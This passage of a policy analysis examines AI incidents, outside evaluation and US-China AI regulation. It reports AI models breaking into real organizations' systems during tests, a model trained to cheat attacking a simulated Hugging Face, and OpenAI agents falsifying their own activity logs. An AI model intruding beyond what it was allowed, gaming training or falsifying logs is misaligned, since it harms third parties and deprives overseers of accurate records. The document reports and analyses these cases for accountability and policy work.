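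Anthropic also suspects that flawed training exercises contributed, especially those that a model can pass only by cheating. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10 percent of its exercises for various faults. To study the effect, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat and put it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested, including Mythos 5, did so. This makes cheating in training a credible cause of the more extreme behaviour, but it does not explain what Mythos 5 did, for which Anthropic has found no single root cause.

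### METR's review and the limits of outside checking

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the outside evaluator for which Anthropic was gathering transcripts in August. The two were discussing an independent review of the intrusions in July, and by 9 September they had signed an agreement for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic described this access in some detail but did not say what METR would be free to publish.

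Eight weeks from 9 September was 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates* listed no report on the intrusions. ITPro noted that a METR review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was already out when Anthropic was still planning its own review.

METR published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn. Both cover sections of Anthropic's August risk report, not the intrusions, but their terms show how much control a company can keep. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic did not veto it and made no redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could tell readers about any removals and whether the conclusions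 depended on the missing information.

On 15 October, shortly before the first of these reviews came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This fulfilled a promise Dario Amodei had made in September, when he compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

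SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR's staffing may improve, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

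Even so, the prospect of an outside review has already been useful, because Anthropic found the January intrusion while preparing files for METR. That was seven months after the intrusion happened, and Anthropic's own search had missed it. None of the organizations that Anthropic reached in July had detected anything, and they might never have known without its disclosure. The Next Web argued that laws requiring companies to report serious incidents take effect only once a company knows about one, and that Anthropic had found out through a search that few developers have the resources to run.

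Constellation Research raised the possibility, in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, that the July disclosure was marketing. An AI company may well benefit when people hear how capable its models are. But Anthropic stressed in its July account that the models had exploited basic weaknesses, and in its September account it admitted that it had released the worse-behaved of two versions of Mythos 5, which seems unlikely to help its marketing.

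Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers can test its reading of the most serious case. It has not named the victims and has withheld the other transcripts to protect them. Until METR reports, Anthropic is the only source for the number of incidents, the extent of the damage and the results of the replays. METR has access to these records only because Anthropic invited it, and the third-party audits that Yuyuan Tantian demanded would be limited in the same way if they required the company's consent.

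## Security threat or commercial competition

The post's first condition is that Washington and Beijing separate real security threats from technological competition. Yuyuan Tantian cites Anthropic as a company that mixes up the two. Anthropic shuts out Chinese customers, accuses Chinese developers of copying its models and lobbies for tighter export controls, citing security each time. The developers it accuses are also its competitors. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, its rivals or one of the two governments, all of which have something to gain.

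### The ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China. On 4 September 2025, the company extended the exclusion to Chinese-controlled businesses in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. A design studio in Singapore would lose access if a Shanghai company owned 60 percent of it, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

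Anthropic argued that Beijing can compel companies to hand over data or cooperate with its intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that ended up serving the Chinese military, and warned that they could use distillation to improve their own AI and compete globally with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This last concern is commercial, although the statement is about national security, and it supports the post's complaint better than any evidence the post cites.

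But the ban also cost Anthropic money. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the ban as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Some get it through unofficial resellers.

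Anthropic's ban turns away people who prefer Claude, so it seems poorly suited to protecting market share. As a purely commercial decision, it makes sense only if keeping Claude's answers away from Chinese AI developers is worth more than the lost sales.

### The distillation accusations

Anthropic has published or sent to Congress several sets of figures on how much Chinese developers took from Claude.

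| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the total below |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the total below |
| These three together | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
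| Alibaba, June accusation | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September accusation | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The June figures come from a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The September figures come from a 154-page report in which Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers, including the phone maker Xiaomi, according to ThePrint. The two Alibaba periods overlap by more than a month, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

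Anthropic compared IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata (the technical details that accompany each message) to decide who was behind the accounts. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Unnamed companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their own systems. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

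The switch to a new model is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary programmers also try new versions right away. The content of the requests is stronger evidence. In some, users asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. An ordinary customer has little use for this, but a developer can train a model on it. Anthropic also saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of a single prompt tens of thousands of times.

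The totals are weaker evidence than they appear. In the June accusation, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The labs also bought access through resellers who, according to Anthropic, mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the exchanges may therefore have come from engineers who only wanted help with their code, and the February announcement includes no estimate of how many Anthropic might have misattributed.

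Outsiders cannot check the counts, because the logs are on Anthropic's servers, but they can examine the Chinese models. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. One would expect this from a model trained on many of Claude's answers, but the web also contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a developer can collect it unintentionally. Moonshot's training data would be much better evidence than how the model identifies itself.

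In *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, Alberto writes that the White House went further in July and concluded that Moonshot had used a sophisticated attack to exploit Anthropic's Fable model. The dates limit how much Moonshot could have gained. Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June before Washington's order took it offline, and it returned on 1 July, the same month Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot may have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it probably did not have time to build one from them.

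### How the accused and Beijing replied

Alibaba did not respond to Reuters when the June letter became public, or to the *Global Times*, but it banned Claude Code from its offices a few weeks later. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale and accused Washington of politicising the issue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). Deutsche Welle's Chinese service (2026) reported that in late July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, Beijing accused American companies of distillation too and threatened countermeasures.

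Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, defended distillation in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He said that the whole industry uses it and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, but McGuire notes that American labs do not distill each other's models, which their terms of service forbid. Tian's argument also does not cover the fraudulent accounts.

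Chinese regulators seem to have taken part of the accusation seriously. Anthropic alleged in September that DeepSeek and Moonshot were routing their users' sensitive data to Claude. China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation doesn't establish that the allegation is true, but if it is, two Chinese companies sent an American company far more revealing information than the hidden marker did. Anthropic presumably had to look at the contents of the messages to make the allegation.

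### When copying becomes a security problem

Anthropic's security argument is that American companies build safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, and that a model trained on stolen answers is "unlikely to retain" them. If the developer then publishes the model, anyone can use it. In the Alibaba letter, Anthropic said distillation would help Chinese companies match Mythos's hacking ability sooner and would help the Chinese military. It also complained of "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", as quoted by Lawfare, but that argument is mainly about money.

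The February announcement includes no test of whether distilled models are less safe than others. A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave out safeguards just as easily. The danger depends on what a model can do and who can use it, so a distilled model with modest abilities is only a commercial concern. Distillation matters for security mainly because it may give developers models with dangerous abilities sooner.

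Nobody outside the companies knows how much American models have sped up the Chinese labs' progress. Anthropic claims that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from those models. DeepSeek, the best known of the labs, accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 percent of the February total. Carefully chosen examples can teach a model a narrow skill, so these exchanges may still have been a real help to DeepSeek, but it is hard to see how they could explain most of its success.

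Anthropic's reports on misuse give more direct evidence of danger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance and biological research. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that some cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. In most of the operations, Claude carried out or coordinated the work rather than just answering questions. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate, but the public has to rely on the company's account of the operations.

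The operators in these cases used Claude, an American model, so the cases justify checking who uses Claude but aren't evidence that a cheap Chinese model is a threat.

### The 2028 paper and its critics

"2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership", which Anthropic released during the Beijing summit, combines security and commerce most openly. To preserve a long American lead, Anthropic recommended tighter controls on chips, less Chinese access to American models, penalties for distillation, and more government promotion of American AI abroad. Science and Technology Daily pointed out that Anthropic would profit from all of this. According to a comparison the newspaper cited, generating 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. A company with such prices has good reason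 to fear cheap competitors, which doesn't make its recommendations wrong but is a reason to want independent evidence for them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic argued that a government could put a new military capability into use "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that armies took decades to make full use of electricity, and that the gains came mostly in communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also doubted that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. If the important effects are ten years away or more, he argued, chip controls look like a worse policy because China has time to build its own chip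 industry.

Ding's history is persuasive about armies and factories but less so about hacking, where an attacker needs only computers and can use a new ability almost immediately. Banks were rushing to repair their systems soon after the first preview of Mythos. One reader also objected that Ding hardly considers what happens if AI speeds up its own development. Ding mentions the possibility but mainly replies that organizations would still need time to adapt.

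Ding also disputed the paper's argument that a long American lead would make AI safer because developers in a close race cut corners. He cited research by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that when competitors keep their progress private, adding more of them makes the outcome worse at low capability and better at high capability. He warned that tighter chip controls would damage the cooperation on AI safety that Anthropic says it wants.

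By autumn, critics had turned from the paper to the company's role. 新京报's editorial *拿下史上最大IPO，谁有权定义AI安全边界？* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's stock market listing in November, accused the company of trying to be both player and referee. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya suspected that Amodei, who had just published another essay on China, wanted control over AI more than safety. Neither critic is neutral, and like Yuyuan Tantian, they can only guess at Amodei's motives.

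### Mythos and Chinese fears

China has its own security complaint. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials promote cheap, open AI in public but privately worry that someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. The fear is reasonable because the model can find serious flaws in software that Chinese companies also use, and Anthropic's tools had already helped the Pentagon with cyber operations.

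Anthropic withheld the model from nearly every company in the world, not only Chinese ones. It first gave about 50 organizations access and then proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House objected, partly on security grounds and partly because some officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Restricting access this widely meant losing possible sales, which fits a security motive better than a plan to hold back competitors.

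The restricted release still left China at a disadvantage. An American bank in the program could use Mythos to search its private code for flaws, while a bank in Shanghai had to wait for repairs to software that both used. Yet wider access would not have solved the problem, because attackers would have gained access too. If Beijing is serious about its offer to restrict dangerous capabilities jointly, Mythos should be among the first models covered, and an agreement would require roughly the same limits on its release.

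### The 2.7 percent gap

Yuyuan Tantian cites Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent to show that Chinese models have almost caught up. Arena, the public ranking behind the figure, converts users' votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. The best models have ratings of roughly 1,500, so a 2.7 percent difference is about 40 points. The standard chess formula gives the share of votes that the stronger model would win:

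```
1 / (1 + 10^(-40/400)) ≈ 0.56
```

People would prefer the American answer to the Chinese one about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings means little by itself, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though voters' preferences would be the same.

Arena also measures mostly which everyday answers people prefer, and many good models answer everyday questions about equally well. It can rank only models that the public can use, so it leaves out Mythos. The figure dates from March, before the release of Fable 5 or Kimi K3.

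Other estimates from the summer describe the gap in months or as a share of capability. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind and that programmers could easily notice the difference. Kyle Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* (Brookings, 2026) estimates that they offer about 90 percent of the capabilities of American models at a lower price. Both estimates are compatible with the Arena result, since a model can be half a year behind and still win many votes.

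The small gap supports the post's point about competition, because many customers would accept a slightly worse answer for much less money. It does not support the post's argument about security, since a Chinese model that can do nearly everything an American one can is also nearly as dangerous. If Qian's estimate held for hacking, a Chinese equivalent of the Mythos preview could appear between autumn 2026 and early 2027.

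### Kimi K3 on American clouds

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a discussion from CISS, a Tsinghua University institute, describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world. The discussion also reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating to offer the model, but it cites only an unnamed disclosure (另有披露), with no outlet or date.

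The talks are plausible. Ding points out that the American startup Perplexity let subscribers use Kimi K2.5 and had earlier offered a DeepSeek model retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told WIRED that it is Americans who tend to see a product as tainted because it comes from a rival.

Hosting Kimi K3 on an American cloud service would also remove one real security concern. If Amazon ran the model on its own servers, Moonshot would not receive customers' messages, so Beijing could not order it to hand them over. This would not add missing safeguards or fix flaws hidden in the model. The three cloud companies sell what customers ask for, so their interest would show that Kimi K3 is competitive, but not that anyone has found it safe.

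### Drawing a line around hacking

Advanced hacking ability is a good test of the first condition, because both governments fear it. They would need a definition that a tester could apply, such as whether a model can, without human help, find an unknown flaw in common software and use it to take over a well-defended network.

Defenders need to be able to find flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic to look for flaws in its own software with Mythos. A rule against finding flaws would prevent this use, so the rule would have to allow finding them and ban exploiting them. But finding and explaining a flaw is already much of an attacker's work. The governments might have to allow the ability and restrict who can use it.

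The two governments would then need a shared test. The targets would have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass or fail. Neither government would want to contribute a real flaw that its own spies might use, so the testers would probably have to build artificial networks and keep them off the internet, which Anthropic and its partner failed to do. They would also have to decide whether to leave the models' safeguards on. Anthropic could fairly argue that its filters are part of the product. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, so the governments would learn much less from testing Kimi K3 with them in place.

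If Mythos crossed the line and Kimi K3 did not, Washington could no longer treat Kimi K3's hacking ability as a security threat, though it could still complain about distillation. If Moonshot's next model crossed the line, Beijing would have to stop the company from publishing it. One of the main questions in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion recorded just after Kimi K3 came out, was whether Beijing has any way to catch such a model before release.

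The same rule would hurt Moonshot more than Anthropic. Anthropic can sell a restricted model to approved customers and cut off anyone who misuses it, while Moonshot cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The rule would protect closed American models, and Beijing could call it a trick to do so, but the difference in risk is also real.

Each side would also worry about what the other did with the results. Anthropic warned in its paper that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos, the Communist Party would have had it first. Ding conceded that this concern had some validity, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply to AI developers, though the rules are unclear about who must report what. Chinese negotiators could raise the same concern about Anthropic, since the White House already influences who may use Mythos.

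The hardest problem is that hacking and programming both require reading code, noticing mistakes and trying things until one works. Programming is Claude's most important market, and Anthropic says coding was among the abilities Moonshot and MiniMax tried to copy. A strict limit on hacking would therefore also limit the products that American and Chinese companies most want to sell. A loose limit would cover only a few models at first, but ordinary programming tools would reach it as they improved, and the governments would have to renegotiate.

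## The rules that bind American and Chinese AI companies

The second condition is that Washington first prove its safety rules bind American companies, which is hardest to do at the federal level. Yuyuan Tantian mainly cited an executive order that developers are free to ignore. But California has binding rules backed by fines, and Washington twice used its power against Anthropic in the first half of 2026. China's binding rules apply to far more companies, but regulators wrote them mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. The rules contain little about models that can hack.

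### What the executive order asks

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also known as Executive Order 14409. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

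- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help choose those partners, which would get early access so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that this arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to participate or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

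Yuyuan Tantian was right that the government's access shrank from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR, which compared the signed order with a rejected May draft in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found that some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the change the industry's "latest victory". But the 90-day review would also have been voluntary, so the change did not free companies from any obligation. The post also said that the final text repeatedly calls participation voluntary, but the word "voluntary" appears only twice, and only one of those passages is about access to models. The order's sentence ruling out mandatory licensing is much better evidence for the post's argument.

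An earlier decision would have been even better evidence that Washington gave up a binding rule. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Washington did not give up a binding rule between the two drafts in 2026.

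### From a secret framework to a promise of audits

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

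People briefed on the meetings described the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It exempts open models. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

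The secrecy worried companies that had not been invited. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that they might stay out because they knew too little about the framework to join. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still had not published it on 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres assess the models instead, because these centres don't depend on money from AI developers.

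The framework exempts open models, which complicates the post's account of rules that favour closed American companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models openly, so the framework would not cover those models even if the companies were American. Anthropic's best models are closed, so it covers them. Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, suggested in *The White House Convenes the AI Companies* (2026) that government testing might also help closed models by giving them a credential for federal contracts. He thought Washington had exempted open models partly because nobody can recall one after release, and partly because restricting them would hurt American developers without stopping Chinese ones.

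Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House at the end of September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but neither he nor the companies announced any way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

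The companies then accepted deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board review by the same date. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

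These audits are the closest Washington has come to what Yuyuan Tantian demanded, though the pressure for them came from the OpenAI incident. They could satisfy Beijing if it wants American companies to accept outside inspection, but not if it wants proof of a binding rule, because companies can abandon their pledges.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of very large models and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

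Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services. According to the legal text on CounselStack, a report includes a short statement of what happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The state may share them with the legislature and the governor, with trade secrets removed. From 2027 it will publish anonymized annual summaries.

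The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the risk to its reputation may matter more.

New York's RAISE Act will add a second set of rules from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. During negotiations, New York cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law also dropped a requirement for third-party audits.

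In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. Two years later he signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Setting standards for how auditors work is different from requiring companies to hire them.

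The state laws impose legally binding safety rules on American companies, so the broadest version of the post's complaint is false. But these laws are a weak response to Beijing, because they were passed by states, and the federal government would be the one negotiating with China. The federal government has also opposed many state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

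### Whether Anthropic had to disclose anything

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the three intrusions. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the law required OpenAI to report its incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, a death or damage above $1 billion. Even theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, qualifies only if it results in such harm, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

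In the fourth kind, a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls, whether or not this causes harm. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's incident might meet parts of this definition but doubted that it met every part.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, which reported the testimony, wrote that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's incidents either. Anthropic had the stronger case for not reporting, because OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, while Anthropic found no sign that its models tried to hide what they had done.

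Anthropic published its account six days after identifying the incidents, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by three days. A report under either law would have gone to state officials, so the public learned much more from Anthropic's voluntary post than it would have from a required report.

Other laws prohibit breaking into computers but do not require the intruder to disclose it. The June executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break in, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is difficult when the company believed its model was in a sealed test. Civil lawsuits may be easier. OpenAI faces one over the Hugging Face breach, and its opponents argue that a model's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus of "significant and unpredictable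 legal claims".

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover the hidden marker, because it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Privacy law is more relevant. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and California requires many companies to tell people what kinds of personal information they collect. Anthropic could reply that a yes-or-no answer about a time zone does not identify anyone. European law is stricter and generally requires consent before a company reads any information from a user's device, personal or not, unless the service needs that information to work. Affected programmers in Europe therefore had a better legal argument than those in the United States.

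No American safety law clearly required Anthropic to disclose either the marker or the intrusions. The public learned about the marker because users reverse-engineered the program, and about the intrusions because Anthropic chose to disclose them. These facts are the best support for the second condition, stronger than anything in the post.

### When Washington did not yield

On 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The disclaimer covered only the framework and left the government's other powers intact. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect the industry's willingness to comply. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, which gave developers a good reason to join the nominally voluntary review.

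The restriction contradicts the post's claim that nobody stops Anthropic. But it would be awkward for Washington to cite it to Beijing, because it was meant to keep a powerful model away from foreigners and did nothing to protect foreign users from Anthropic.

The Pentagon dispute is an even clearer case of the government refusing to give way. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026) reports that Claude was the first commercial large language model on classified American military networks. The military used it through Palantir's systems to process intelligence and simulate operations. This broadly supports Yuyuan Tantian's description of the work, except that the post attributed it to Claude Code. Amodei listed nearly the same uses in a public statement in February, but he was describing the Claude model.

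Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to select targets for attack without human control. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 17:01 on 27 February to remove these limits and allow use for "all lawful purposes". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from federal business, or use the Defense Production Act to take and modify the model. Anthropic refused, and about an hour before the deadline Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. That period was due to end on 27 August, three days before the post appeared.

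The Pentagon also carried out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, The Next Web reported. In August, another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The dispute undercuts the post's portrayal of a government that always retreats. But it does not show the government enforcing safety rules, because Washington used its power to make Anthropic remove restrictions the company had chosen for itself. Together with the June order, the dispute suggests that officials act forcefully when they see a national security interest and otherwise leave companies to regulate themselves. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, wrote that the country lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating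 frontier models, as quoted by TechCentral.ie. China could fairly ask for such a process, but it would be harder to argue that American companies do whatever they like.

### Lobbying and donations

Yuyuan Tantian claimed that Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Companies must report this spending every quarter, and Anthropic's reports for 2025 add up to about $3 million. Meta spent more than $20 million that year. The claim is plausible, but it sounds more dramatic than it is because Anthropic's 2025 spending was low.

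The $40 million contribution pays for political campaigns rather than meetings with officials. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The post gives twice that amount and names no recipient, so if its figure is correct, it must include at least one other gift. Anthropic's opponents have also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

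The rules that Anthropic supports are better evidence of its aims than the sums. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. The law puts the same duties on Anthropic as on OpenAI or Google, spares smaller competitors most of them, and doesn't let Anthropic decide which models are dangerous. Anthropic had already published the kind of safety plan the law requires, so it had less work to do than a developer starting from nothing. That advantage is much less than the "power to define" that the post describes. Anthropic's lobbying for tighter chip controls fits the accusation better, because the controls would directly weaken its Chinese competitors.

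### China's rules for its own developers

China regulates AI mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion, which in practice includes almost any chatbot. Officials review the application and test the service before it launches. Several hundred services had completed the process by the end of 2025.

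The technical standard for the assessment came out in 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version sets these minimum requirements:

- People check at least 4,000 samples of the training data and find at least 96 percent acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers are acceptable.
- The model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

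The test questions cover 31 risks. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the state. Others concern discrimination, trade secrets, personal rights and accuracy. The 31 risks do not include the ability to break into a computer network or help design a biological weapon. The 2024 standard advised developers to watch for such dangers but set no test or pass mark for them, so a model could satisfy the standard and still be as dangerous as Mythos.

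The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. They would not cover a Chinese laboratory testing an unreleased model, as Anthropic was when the intrusions happened. It is unclear how they apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights for download but runs no chatbot in China.

China's labelling rules are stricter than its rules on dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025, services have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the company that produced the content. Chinese rules also require many AI services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. So China does not object in principle to hidden signals or to identifying users, but it announced these rules, while Anthropic told nobody about its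 marker.

Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. They require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. Serious incidents include leaks of more than a million people's personal information. These deadlines are far shorter than California's, but the duty to report falls on the organization whose systems were damaged. The several hundred rows of data that Anthropic first reported would also be far below the threshold. A Chinese developer whose model did the same thing would probably have had no clear duty to report it either.

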